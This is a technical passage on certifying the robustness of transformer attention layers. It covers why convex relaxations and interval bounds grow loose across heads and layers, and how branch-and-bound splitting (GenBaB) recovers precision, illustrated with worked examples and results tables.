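To prove equality, Fel and colleagues split a target output into one point per polytope and choose a query that gives each head the weights that produce its point. The first of two obstacles for real heads is the size of the query. According to *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, queries in GPT-2 small have 64 coordinates. With fixed keys, such a query can freely set the weights of at most 65 keys, because the scores have 64 degrees of freedom and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the softmax.

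The other obstacle is that all the queries come from the same token. A token in GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, just enough for twelve 64-dimensional queries, so an unrestricted token might still produce the required query for every head. But a verifier restricts the token to a small perturbation set. If that set is a ball, moving one head's query as far as possible can take the whole radius, leaving no perturbation to adjust the other heads' queries.

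### Two heads that read the same number

Two heads with two keys each are enough to show the effect. In both heads the keys have the values 1 and 0, so the output is simply the weight of the first key. Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) be the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into an attention weight. Both heads read the same x in [−1, 1], and their outputs are

a = σ(4x) and b = σ(4x − 2).

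| x | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| −0.5 | 0.119 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.881 |

Each head's output covers an interval, which is convex, but the pair (a, b) traces a curve in the plane. Eliminating x gives b = a/(a + e²(1 − a)), which lies below the straight line between the curve's endpoints. That line's midpoint is (0.50, 0.44), but a is 0.50 only at x = 0, where b is 0.12, so the midpoint is not in the output set and the set is not convex.

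If the heads took two independent inputs x and x′, their outputs would fill the rectangle with a between 0.018 and 0.982 and b between 0.002 and 0.881. This rectangle is the Minkowski sum of the two heads' ranges. The non-convexity therefore comes from the shared input, but the heads also have to respond to that input in different nonlinear ways. If the second head were σ(−4x), for example, the outputs would lie on the straight segment a + b = 1, which is convex.

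The set of combined head outputs can remain non-convex after multiplication by the output matrix. In GPT-2 small, the twelve heads produce 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and the output matrix maps them to another 768. If that matrix is invertible, the set is convex after the multiplication if and only if it was convex before.

Sharper attention widens the gap between the curve and the straight line joining its ends. Fel and colleagues show that once one key's score is clearly higher than the others, the head's output lies close to that key's value, at a distance that shrinks exponentially as the score gap grows. Multiplying both score differences by ten makes the curve run along the bottom of the unit square and then up its right side. The midpoint between its ends is almost exactly (0.5, 0.5), while the reachable output with a = 0.5 has b close to zero.

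### Does the hollow disappear for small perturbations?

Let x range over [−ρ, ρ] instead. The midpoint of the outputs at x = −ρ and x = ρ always has a = 0.5, so we can compare its b with 0.119, the true value of b at a = 0.5.

| ρ | Range covered by b | Midpoint's b minus true b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.878 | 0.322 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0.0848 | 0.0064 | 7.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.0084 | 0.000064 | 0.8% |

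For small perturbations, the curve is nearly straight, so replacing it with its convex hull introduces an error that shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius.

Under some conditions the reachable set is exactly convex. *Convexity of a Small Ball Under Quadratic Map* (Dymarsky, 2014) describes a principle due to Polyak that applies when a smooth map's Jacobian (its matrix of first derivatives) has full row rank at the centre of a ball, so that a small step in the input can move the output in any direction. The image of the ball is then convex if the ball's radius is at most ν/(2L), where ν is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian at the centre and L is an upper bound on how fast the Jacobian changes. Dymarsky calls this radius very conservative and derives the best possible one for quadratic maps, which include attention scores when the query and the keys both vary.

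Two heads that depend only on x don't meet the condition, because one input can't move two outputs independently. If the second head also reads another coordinate y of the token, so that b = σ(4x + 4y − 2), Polyak's formula guarantees that the set of outputs is convex when (x, y) ranges over a disc of radius up to about 0.058.

For a square, in contrast, the output set is non-convex however small the square is. Let x and y each range over [−0.05, 0.05]. With y = 0.05, the inputs x = −0.05 and x = 0.05 give outputs whose midpoint is (0.5, 0.1436). This midpoint is outside the set, because a = 0.5 requires x = 0, where b is at most 0.1419. The top edge of the square maps to a curve that dips in the middle, and the same happens for smaller squares. *Computing abstractions of nonlinear systems* (2009) makes a similar point about control systems, where small balls of starting points lead to convex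 sets, but smooth, strictly convex starting sets need not.

For a whole attention layer, the rank condition usually fails as well. When one word of a sentence varies, its embedding's d coordinates affect the outputs at all n positions, which have nd coordinates. The reachable set is then at most a d-dimensional surface in an nd-dimensional space, so it can be convex only if it is flat.

### Why a linear margin is unaffected

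Non-convexity does no harm if the only remaining step is to compute a linear margin. Let m be such a margin, possibly with a constant term. Any point y in the convex hull is a weighted average of reachable outputs,

y = λ₁y₁ + … + λ_k y_k,

where the λs are nonnegative and add up to one. Because m is linear,

m(y) = λ₁m(y₁) + … + λ_k m(y_k).

The margin at y is therefore an average of margins the network can produce. It lies between the lowest and highest of them, so taking the convex hull of the output set changes neither the minimum nor the maximum margin.

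For the two heads, the margin a − b on the curve ranges from 0.016 at x = −1 to 0.462 at x = 0.25. Its range on the hull is the same, so the hull is enough to prove that a always exceeds b, even though it contains many points that no input produces.

The argument also covers classifiers with more than two classes. At a weighted average of outputs, each margin is the same weighted average of its values at those outputs. So if all the margins are positive on the reachable set, they are also positive on its convex hull.

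This applies wherever the rest of the computation is linear. Rezazadeh and Davoodi first tested Vertex-CROWN on small MNIST classifiers in which a linear classifier directly follows the attention layer, so the non-convexity of the heads' joint output set cannot explain any of the looseness they measured. In a deeper model, the residual connection adds each head's output linearly. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* points out that a head's direct contribution to the margin is then linear in its output, provided that the scale of the final layer normalisation is held fixed.

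Using the exact convex hull of the output set loses no precision here, but computing how far the hull extends in a given direction is the same NP-hard problem as finding the worst case.

### What the hull costs before a later product

The next attention layer multiplies queries by keys, and both may depend on the two heads. Suppose that one query coordinate equals b and the matching key coordinate equals 1 − a. Their product is

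b(1 − a) = σ(4x − 2) · σ(−4x).

As x rises, the first factor grows and the second shrinks. Their product reaches its maximum of 0.072 at x = 0.25, where both factors are 0.269. On the convex hull, the product reaches 0.221 near the midpoint (0.50, 0.44), about three times the true maximum.

At the ends of the curve, the product is only 0.002 and 0.016, because one factor is small at each end. Averaging the two end outputs makes both factors moderate. The product at the averaged output can then be far larger than the average of its values at the two ends, whereas a linear function would equal that average.

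Keeping x in the constraints doesn't exclude the false point. Any convex set that contains the triples (x, a, b) at x = −1 and x = 1 also contains their average, (0, 0.50, 0.44).

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove a general version of this for networks with ReLUs in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. If a network is split into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂, even the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time can't give a better lower bound than the minimum of f₂ over the convex hull of f₁'s outputs. This is because constraints from later layers can't remove the points in that hull that f₁ never outputs.

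Their example has inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and two ReLUs:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If one of them is zero, the other can be as large as 2. The reachable set is therefore a triangle with two spikes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the distance to the point (1, 1) measured along the axes. On the reachable set, this distance is at least 1. But (1, 1) is the midpoint of the two tips, so it lies in the convex hull, and the minimum distance there is 0.

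Multiplying the last layer's weights by a large enough constant makes the error as large as one likes. Mao and colleagues show that, for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100 per cent, relaxing that many layers together still leaves an arbitrarily large error on some network. Their construction puts enough identity layers between f₁ and f₂ that no group of layers relaxed together can link the two. Only the convex hull of the whole input-output map gives exact bounds for every network.

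The result extends to other activations, including the logistic function, which the softmax reduces to when there are two keys. But these results describe the worst-case network and don't estimate the error in a trained transformer.

### Bounding the heads one at a time

Most verifiers bound each head separately and add the bounds, rather than computing the joint convex hull of the heads' outputs. This loses precision even when the reachable set is convex.

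Suppose one head produces σ(4x), another produces σ(−4x), and the output matrix adds them. The sum is always 1, because σ(−4x) = 1 − σ(4x). Interval arithmetic bounds each head separately, so it misses this relationship. For x between −1 and 1, each head lies between 0.018 and 0.982, so interval arithmetic only shows that the sum lies between 0.04 and 1.96.

Linear bounds do better because both heads' bounds depend on the same x. The best upper line for σ(4x) starts at the curve's left end, touches the curve again near x = 0.385, and equals 0.60 at x = 0. The best upper line for σ(−4x) is its mirror image. When the verifier adds the two lines, the slopes cancel, leaving an upper bound of 1.20. The lower bound is likewise 0.80.

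Tuning the slopes can't improve these numbers. Any line above σ(4x) is at least 0.018 at x = −1 and at least 0.823 at x = 0.385, so it is at least 0.60 at x = 0. The same is true of the other head, so the two upper lines sum to at least 1.20 at x = 0. Using all the valid lines for each head at once gives the same result.

A rule that the weights must add up to one, such as the one in DeepT, would not help either, because it only relates weights within one head, and these two weights belong to different heads. A verifier would have to treat σ(4x) + σ(−4x) as a single function to find that it is constant.

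The first pair of heads, a = σ(4x) and b = σ(4x − 2), shows both losses. The last two rows of this table are verifier's sets:

| Set | Bounds on a − b | Upper bound on b(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable set | 0.016 to 0.462 | 0.072 |
| Convex hull | 0.016 to 0.462 | 0.221 |
| Best linear bounds for each head, with shared x | −0.103 to 0.490 | 0.265 |
| Separate intervals | −0.863 to 0.980 | 0.865 |

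For the margin a − b, all the looseness comes from handling the heads separately, and it is enough to prevent a proof that a exceeds b. For the product, most of the increase from 0.072 to 0.265 comes from taking the convex hull. Treating the heads jointly would therefore remove the looseness in the margin bound but leave most of it in the product bound.

Computing a separate interval for each head amounts to bounding the Minkowski sum of the heads' ranges. An explicit description of that sum can become very large. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) builds an example from polytopes of the heads' keys, with 6 vertices for one head, 36 for two and 216 for three. A verifier doesn't have to list the vertices, because the maximum of a linear function over a Minkowski sum is the sum of its maxima over the parts. Adding these maxima takes little computation, but the result is higher than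 the true maximum unless a single input is the worst case for every head.

The loss can grow with the number of heads. Suppose each of twelve heads reads its own part of a token, the token moves within a Euclidean ball, and each head alone can change the margin by up to δ. To first order, the heads together can change it by at most √12·δ, or about 3.5δ, because the twelve parts share the ball's radius. Adding the heads' separate maxima gives 12δ. Linear bound propagation combines the linear parts of the heads' outputs before maximizing over the input, so it avoids this loss for those parts, but not for the nonlinear remainders.

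### Properties that are not linear

Hollows can also matter at the network's final output if the property is not linear. Suppose the pair (a, b) is the final output and must stay out of a disc of radius 0.2 around (0.50, 0.44). The curve stays at least about 0.28 from the centre, so the property holds. But the hull contains the centre, so no convex enclosure of the outputs can prove it.

A convex enclosure can prove that the outputs avoid such a disc only if a straight line separates the outputs from the disc. No line does so here, because the disc lies in the hollow of the curve, and any line with the whole curve on one side has the disc's centre on that side too. If the task is instead to prove that the outputs stay inside a convex safe region, the hull is again enough, because any convex region that contains the reachable set also contains its hull.

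*Settling* (Saad Saoud, 2026) gives an example from path planning in which two routes pass an obstacle safely but their average runs into it. Any convex enclosure that contains both routes must also contain their average.

Some classification properties have the same difficulty. Suppose a three-class classifier only has to rank the correct class in the top two. Let the correct class score 0 on two inputs, and let the other two classes score (3, −1) on the first input and (−1, 3) on the second. Both outputs satisfy the property because only one other class scores above 0 in each. Averaging the outputs gives the other classes (1, 1), which ranks the correct class last.

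A verifier can reduce such a property to a linear requirement on a single number, such as the distance to an unsafe point or the larger of two margins, by adding layers that compute that number. Those layers are nonlinear, so replacing the original output, now an intermediate quantity, with its convex hull can again introduce false violations. To exclude them, the verifier has to split the problem or use a set that can be non-convex, such as a polynomial zonotope.

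## How the error grows from layer to layer

Each transformer block takes the previous block's output as its input, so a verifier uses its enclosure of that output to bound the next block. If the enclosure is too large, the next block's relaxations have to hold over wider ranges than the true ones, which makes them looser than necessary. The enclosure they produce is then used to bound the block after that.

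Most relaxation errors grow with the square of the width of the input ranges, including those of the McCormick planes and of a chord of the exponential over a short interval. If every range is twice as wide as it should be, these errors are about four times as large.

A toy recursion shows the pattern. Its constants are arbitrary and don't describe any real network. Suppose each layer multiplies the true width w of a range by 1.5, and the verifier's relaxation adds half the width squared, so that the certified width follows

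w → 1.5w + 0.5w².

The table gives the certified width divided by the true width.

| Layers | Start 0.01 | Start 0.1 | Start 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 2.30 | 7.34 |

With a starting width of 0.01, the verifier overestimates the width by 7 per cent after six layers. With a starting width of 0.1, it overestimates by a factor of 2.3, and doubling the starting width to 0.2 more than triples that factor. Most of the error arises in the last layers, where the widths are large enough for the squared term to matter. A certificate can therefore go from nearly exact to useless over a fairly narrow range of radii.

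### Boxes lose precision even under linear maps

This feedback fades as the radius shrinks. Interval arithmetic also suffers from the *wrapping effect*, which does not fade and occurs even when every operation is linear. A linear map usually turns a box into a tilted shape, and the verifier has to enclose that shape in a new, larger box.

Applying the map from (x₁, x₂) to ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2) twice returns the original point, so six applications to the square [−1, 1]² give the same square. A verifier that computes a new box after each step multiplies the half-width by √2 every time, so its final box has half-width 8 instead of 1. The factor would also be 8 for a starting square of half-width 0.001.

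Back-substitution avoids this by multiplying the matrices together before computing any range. Here the six matrices multiply to the identity, and the range is exact. Zonotopes avoid it too, because a linear map only recombines their coefficients.

Wrapping can be much worse in higher dimensions. In d dimensions, a matrix that preserves Euclidean length can still multiply the half-width of a box by up to √d, which is 16 for the models that Shi and colleagues tested, whose hidden size is 256. Each block also applies several matrices in succession. When they perturbed one word and measured the perturbation by Euclidean distance, each added layer reduced the average radius that intervals could certify by a factor of about 300 to 1,400. Wrapping can't be the only cause, since intervals also ignore every dependence inside the products and the softmax.

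Linear bounds can reintroduce some of the wrapping. In the forward pass that Shi and colleagues use for attention, relaxation errors open a gap between each quantity's lower and upper linear functions, and a later matrix combines these gaps as it would combine interval widths. Wrapping therefore affects the accumulated error but not the linear part of the bound. When their method bounds a later layer, it works backward only to the nearest attention layer and then inserts the stored linear functions, so it cannot undo this loss. In a zonotope, each relaxation error has its own symbol, so later matrices can still cancel it.

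### Residual connections, normalisation and the feedforward part

A residual connection adds a block's output a to its input z. Addition needs no relaxation, but the bounds on the sum can still be loose if the verifier has discarded information about how a depends on z. Suppose z lies in [−1, 1] and a = −z/2. The sum is z/2, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the separate ranges of z and a gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times too wide. After six such blocks, the range is 3⁶ = 729 times too wide.

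Linear bounds and zonotopes collect the coefficients of z first and get the exact result, but they keep only the linear part of the relation. Any relaxation error in a also enters the sum, and the direct path then carries it through later blocks at full size. The 1.5 in the toy recursion could describe a residual block, with 1 for the direct path and 0.5 for the block's own response.

In GPT-2, layer normalisation acts only on the copy of the signal that the heads or the feedforward part read, so the direct path bypasses it. In the encoders that Liu and colleagues verify, it comes after the addition, so the whole signal passes through it. In both cases, the verifier has to bound the standard deviation that the normalisation divides by.

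For example, a token with 768 coordinates, half of them 1 and half −1, has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose it can move in any direction by up to 2.77, a tenth of its length. Its variance is its squared length after the mean is subtracted, divided by 768, so it can only range from 0.81 to 1.21. A single coordinate, however, could change by the full 2.77, so one that starts at 1 can range from about −1.77 to 3.77.

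| Treatment of the squares | Lower bound on variance | Upper bound on variance |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, each lower line nonnegative | 0 | 8.9 |
| One at a time, lower lines tangent at the original token | 0.80 | 8.9 |
| True range | 0.81 | 1.21 |

The first row follows Shi and colleagues' rule, which keeps each square's lower line nonnegative so that the square root in the next step always has a valid input. For these coordinates, the only line the rule allows is the one at zero, which causes the division by a very small number.

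The tangent lines in the second row go below zero for individual coordinates, but their sum never does on this ball. A better choice of lines therefore removes almost all of the error in the lower bound. It might also have made the collapse that Shi and colleagues saw when they restored the division less severe. But no choice of lines brings the upper bound of 8.9 below about 8.7.

The feedforward part adds no dependencies between positions, but it adds many nonlinear units, 3,072 per token in GPT-2 small. If a unit is a ReLU, an enclosure that is only slightly too wide can make an exact step inexact. Suppose the true input range is [0.1, 1.1]. The ReLU is linear there, so its relaxation is exact. If the verifier has only established [−0.1, 1.3], the range crosses zero, and the upper line exceeds the ReLU by as much as 0.093.

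For a range of width w centred on zero, this error is w/4, so it shrinks only in proportion to w. But narrower ranges are also less likely to cross zero, so if the units' inputs are spread evenly around zero, the total error is roughly proportional to w². GPT-2 uses a smooth activation, the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), for which each unit's error is proportional to w².

### A sum of maxima in place of one maximum

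The stubborn upper bound on the variance is an instance of a general result. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* proves it for the *remainder* of a computation, meaning what is left after subtracting the best linear description at the unperturbed input. If F is a block, x̄ its unperturbed input, δ the perturbation and DF(x̄) the matrix of first derivatives, the remainder is

r(δ) = F(x̄ + δ) − F(x̄) − DF(x̄)δ.

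Certifying several blocks in a row requires bounds on such remainders, because the linear parts can be composed without loss.

Suppose the remainder is a sum of terms, one for each nonlinear operation, and the verifier bounds each term from above by a linear function plus a constant. Take an operation whose input t ranges over [−ω, ω] and whose term is ½κt², with positive curvature κ.

1. At both ends of the range the term equals ½κω², so the bounding line must be at least that high there.
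2. A line's value at the midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends. At t = 0 the line is therefore at least ½κω², although the term itself is zero.
3. The unperturbed input puts every operation at its midpoint at the same time. All these excesses occur together at that one input, so the final bound is at least their sum.

For a product of two inputs with half-widths ω and ω′, the same argument over the corners of a box gives an excess of ωω′ times the product's weight in the result.

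The true maximum is smaller because a single perturbation has to serve every operation. Let the perturbation set be a ball of radius ρ, and let operation i have the input gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ is a fixed vector. Its half-width is then ρ‖gᵢ‖. Write Q for the matrix that sums κᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ over all operations. The two quantities are

verifier's bound ≥ ½ρ²(κ₁‖g₁‖² + κ₂‖g₂‖² + …) = ½ρ² · (trace of Q)

true maximum = ½ρ² · (largest eigenvalue of Q).

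The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so the bound is too high by at least a factor of that sum divided by the largest eigenvalue. Ataei calls this ratio the effective rank. It is 1 if every operation responds to the same direction of δ. It is k if k operations respond equally strongly to k perpendicular directions, because the verifier bounds each operation as if δ used the whole radius in that operation's direction.

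In layer normalisation, the operations are the squares of the centred coordinates. Subtracting the mean removes one direction and leaves the others unchanged, so in GPT-2 small the matrix Q has 767 equal nonzero eigenvalues and one zero eigenvalue, which makes the ratio 767. In the variance example, the second-order part of the true upper bound is 0.01, but the verifier computes 7.67.

The factor depends heavily on the shape of the perturbation set. If each coordinate can move independently within a box, all the squares can be large at once, and the same calculation gives a factor of only about 4. After several layers the reachable set is neither a ball nor a box, so neither factor applies directly.

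Optimising slopes doesn't help because the slope drops out in the second step. If tilting a line lowers one end, the other end must rise for the line to remain a bound, so its midpoint value can't fall below the average. In a network with several layers, the slopes also change how strongly later layers weight each operation. Ataei shows that this doesn't affect the leading term, provided that the slopes approach the true derivatives as the radius shrinks. Slopes still matter where the curvature has the favourable sign, as they did for the lower bound on the variance.

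### A test on GPT-2 blocks

Ataei tested the prediction on remainders in GPT-2 small. He let one token at a block's input move within a small ball and examined how far the block's second-order part could shift the output of a head in the next block. The 132 cases covered four pairs of neighbouring blocks, all twelve heads in the later block, and radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the token's length, though one pair was tested only at the two smaller radii. For each case, Ataei compared CROWN's bound on the remainder with the highest value found by search and with the sum of separate maxima from the theorem.

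At the two smaller radii, the highest value found matched the exact second-order maximum to within 1.5 per cent, so the search was reliable and the remainder was quadratic. CROWN's bound was between 1.26 and 2.34 times the predicted sum, with a median of 1.63. Predicted and measured looseness had a rank correlation of 0.98 at these radii and 0.90 over all three. Ataei had stated the predictions before running the computation.

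The predicted looseness had a median of 140 and ranged from 33 to 722. Part of it came from the effective rank, which had a median of 11 for the reason just derived. A further factor of about 14 arose because the verifier bounds each term alone, so terms of opposite sign can't cancel, and because the two factors of a product usually respond to different directions of the perturbation.

The test also shows the feedback within a single block. Ataei's predicted sum uses the input widths that a linear approximation gives for each operation. After the attention step, CROWN's ranges are wider than these. When Ataei recomputed the sum with CROWN's ranges and operations, the bound was only 1.11 to 1.54 times the new sum. Wider ranges therefore account for part of the surplus, and other choices in CROWN's relaxations account for the rest.

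With the softmax counted as one operation, the feedforward activation and the products of attention weights and values made up 79 to 92 per cent of the predicted sum. All the other operations, including both normalisations, made up the rest. Layer normalisation was not the main source of the excess, despite its factor of 767, because it contributed little to the second-order part.

A remainder bound that is 140 times too large inflates the whole certificate by a smaller factor, because the looseness applies only to the second-order part. Suppose that the linear part can move a margin by 1 and the second-order part by 0.01. The verifier bounds the total movement by 1 + 1.4 = 2.4, when the truth is at most 1.01. At a tenth of the radius, the linear part is 0.1 and the second-order part is 0.0001, so the verifier's bound is 0.114, when the truth is at most 0.1001. But if that excess widens the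 ranges for the next block, the verifier must bound that block's second-order part over ranges that are already too wide. The test covers only the first of these steps, because it stops at one head in the following block.

### Certified radii in deeper models

The first evidence on depth comes from Shi and colleagues, who trained models with one, two and three layers. The table shows their averages when one word is perturbed and distance is Euclidean. "Nearest word" is the distance to the closest word that changes the prediction.

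| Model | Certified by intervals | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word | Linear bounds / nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 layer | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 layers | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 3 layers | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

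The distance to the nearest harmful word and the models' accuracy hardly change with depth, but the certified radius falls by a factor of 6.7 on Yelp and 2.6 on SST. This suggests that most of the decline comes from the verifier, not the models. The evidence isn't conclusive because the deeper models could be more fragile at points between words, which the search doesn't check. With two perturbed words, the certified radius fell similarly, from 0.290 to 0.035 on Yelp and from 0.229 to 0.083 on SST.

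The steepness of the decline also depends on the trained model. When Huang and colleagues ran the same method on their own Yelp models, the radius fell by a factor of only 2.4 between one and three layers. Compounding is also not the only cause of a drop after the first layer, because a one-word perturbation leaves almost all the first layer's scores linear.

Shi and colleagues left out large pretrained models such as BERT because they considered them too hard to verify tightly at the time. DeepT was the next advance in depth, in 2021. In the six-layer Yelp comparison by Zhang and colleagues, its average radius was about sixteen times that of the 2020 method. A likely reason is that DeepT's zonotope keeps separate symbols for relaxation errors, while the forward pass in the 2020 method merges those errors at every layer. But DeepT also bounds the softmax differently, and the comparison doesn't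 separate the two effects.

The 2026 results from Liu and colleagues, whose planes gained more in deeper models, are consistent with this pattern. A gain of about 29 per cent per layer, compounded over the five layers after the first, is enough to produce even their best six-layer result, a radius 3.6 times the baseline's. Their average result would need a smaller gain.

Planes that give tighter bounds at one layer can also loosen the bounds at later layers. The rule-based version picks the ReLU line that leaves the smallest area between the bounds, and it certified less than the baseline on some tasks with six-layer Yelp models and with TinyBERT. The area doesn't reflect which direction of error the later layers will amplify. Tuning the planes against the final margin accounts for this, and the tuned version almost never certified less than the baseline.

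Finding the largest radius took the tuned version 33 to 97 times as long as the baseline. This ratio showed no upward trend from one to six layers on SST, because each tuning step takes about as long as one pass of the baseline.

These results show how much the newer planes improve on the older ones, but not how far the certified radii still are from the true ones, because the main comparison includes no attack. The tests by Huang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues also go no deeper than six layers. Ataei uses all twelve layers of GPT-2 small, but certifies one head at a time or studies one block, and lists certification through depth as future work.

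### The convex relaxation barrier and attention

Methods that treat one operation at a time have a known limit on ReLU networks. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that many fast verifiers approximate a single linear programme, which uses the tightest convex relaxation of each ReLU given only the range of that ReLU's input. None of these verifiers can give a better bound than the programme.

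Salman and colleagues then solved the programme exactly for image classifiers, including for the ranges of the hidden neurons, using more than 22 CPU-years. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between the fast verifiers and the best attacks, so better optimisation within the family would not solve the problem. They called this limit a barrier, and Ataei describes the theorem on remainders as its second-order counterpart.

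The barrier depends on relaxing each ReLU from the range of its input alone. A ReLU's input is a weighted sum of other quantities, and a relaxation can use their ranges as well. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [0, 1], and let

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The input of the ReLU lies in [−1, 1], so the usual upper line is h ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 this allows h = 0.5, although the true value is 0. The convex hull over the whole square gives two tighter constraints, h ≤ x₁ and h ≤ x₂, which force h to be 0 at that point.

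The number of such constraints grows exponentially with the number of inputs. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*, made the relaxation practical by keeping a small set of constraints and adding others where they tighten the bound. Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, instead relaxed several ReLUs together, which makes the upper bound exact in the toy network with two ReLUs. Both approaches get past the convex barrier as Salman and colleagues defined it. But Mao and colleagues proved that even the convex hull of a whole layer can be too loose when a nonlinear layer follows.

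Much of this carries over to attention. The counterpart of the ReLU programme would be a verifier that keeps the full convex hull of every product and every softmax weight but still relaxes each of them separately. It would get the same sum of maxima on remainders, because the midpoint argument holds for any number of planes per operation. At the midpoint, every valid plane is at least as high as the average of the corner values.

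The remedies have counterparts too. The exact minimum over a softmax row treats all the weights in the row together, and the moment matrix for a head links its scores, weights and values. Ataei notes that for a purely quadratic remainder on a ball, a moment-matrix relaxation gives the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace, so it has no excess. A version for a whole block could in principle recover much of the factor of 140. But the relaxation for a single head is already slow to solve, and one for a block would be much larger because it combines twelve heads with thousands of activations.

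## What splitting, non-convex sets and exact solvers recover

Every relaxation described so far encloses all the network's behaviour on the perturbation set in one convex set. A verifier can also divide the problem into cases, track sets that need not be convex, or pass the whole network to a solver that searches until it finds the true worst case. These approaches remove errors that no single convex enclosure can remove, but they need a lot of computation even on models far smaller than today's language models.

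### Splitting a range into cases

The heads σ(4x) and σ(−4x), which take the same input x between −1 and 1, always add up to 1, but the best linear bounds for each head only prove that the sum is at most 1.20. If the verifier splits the range of x at zero and bounds each half separately, the larger of the two results is a valid upper bound for the whole range, and it is 1.14. Splitting the range into four equal pieces lowers the bound to 1.04.

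Splitting also helps when convexity itself makes the relaxation loose. With a = σ(4x) and b = σ(4x − 2), the product b(1 − a) has a maximum of 0.072, but it reaches 0.221 on the convex hull of the pairs (a, b). Splitting the range gives each piece its own smaller hull, and together these hulls follow the curve more closely.

| Pieces | Upper bound on σ(4x) + σ(−4x) | Upper bound on b(1 − a) over the hulls |
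|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.096 |
| True maximum | 1 | 0.072 |

Branch and bound repeats this step. It keeps a list of cases, discards each case whose certificate is positive, and splits the others. If the list becomes empty, the property is proved.

Splitting the input range takes little computation when the input is one number. A small colour image has 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers for larger networks therefore split the range of a quantity inside the network. Suppose this quantity y lies in [l, u] and the verifier cuts at p. In the case y ≤ p, it relaxes the next operation over [l, p] only. It can also use the condition y ≤ p by adding β(y − p) to the lower bound on the margin, with β ≥ 0. This term is never positive when y ≤ p, so the bound stays valid, and the verifier tunes β to raise the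 bound. *Beta-CROWN* does this for ReLUs.

Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero removes its relaxation error, because the ReLU is linear on each side. But products and exponentials stay nonlinear after any split, so splitting only reduces their error. Halving the range of one factor halves the error of a product, and halving a short range reduces the error of the exponential's chord to about a quarter.

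Attention also has many more quantities to split, including every coordinate of the queries, keys and values, every score, every attention weight, and the sums and square roots in the softmax and the normalisation. Some splits tighten the relaxations of many operations at once. A key coordinate is multiplied by the matching coordinate of every query, so in a 20-token sentence, splitting it can tighten 20 products.

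### Where GenBaB cuts

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which can split the inputs of all these operations. It has to choose which input to split and where to split it.

GenBaB estimates the gain from each candidate split because computing full bounds for every one would take too long. During its initial run, it stores linear bounds, in terms of the network's input, for each quantity it might split. To score a split, it recomputes only the relaxations immediately after that quantity, then substitutes the stored bounds to estimate the new margin. An older rule for ReLU networks drops the linear terms instead of substituting stored bounds. On a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, replacing that rule with GenBaB's raised the number of verified images from 34 to 57 out of 100.

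The middle of a range is often a poor place to cut. On [−2, 2], the chord of the exponential lies above the curve by up to 3.03. Cutting at 0 reduces the largest error to 0.21 on the left and 1.52 on the right, while cutting at 0.6 reduces it to 0.50 and 0.95. GenBaB chooses the cut that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. It computes these positions in advance, once per model, for a grid of possible ranges, which takes about 12 minutes for a vision transformer. A badly placed cut makes the bounds looser but not unsound, since the two cases always cover the whole range.

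Shi, Jin and colleagues tested GenBaB on small vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They trained the models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, to resist attacks, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 1/255. They removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those on which an attack succeeded, then kept at most 100 per model. The table gives the number of images verified, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

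| Model | DeepT | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB | Images in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Splitting raised the number of verified images from 22 to 242 out of 300. Splitting only the ReLUs verified 235, so also splitting in attention and normalisation added seven. A split eliminates a ReLU's error but only reduces a product's, so splitting ReLUs is probably the better use of limited time. The small gain therefore doesn't show that attention caused little of the looseness.

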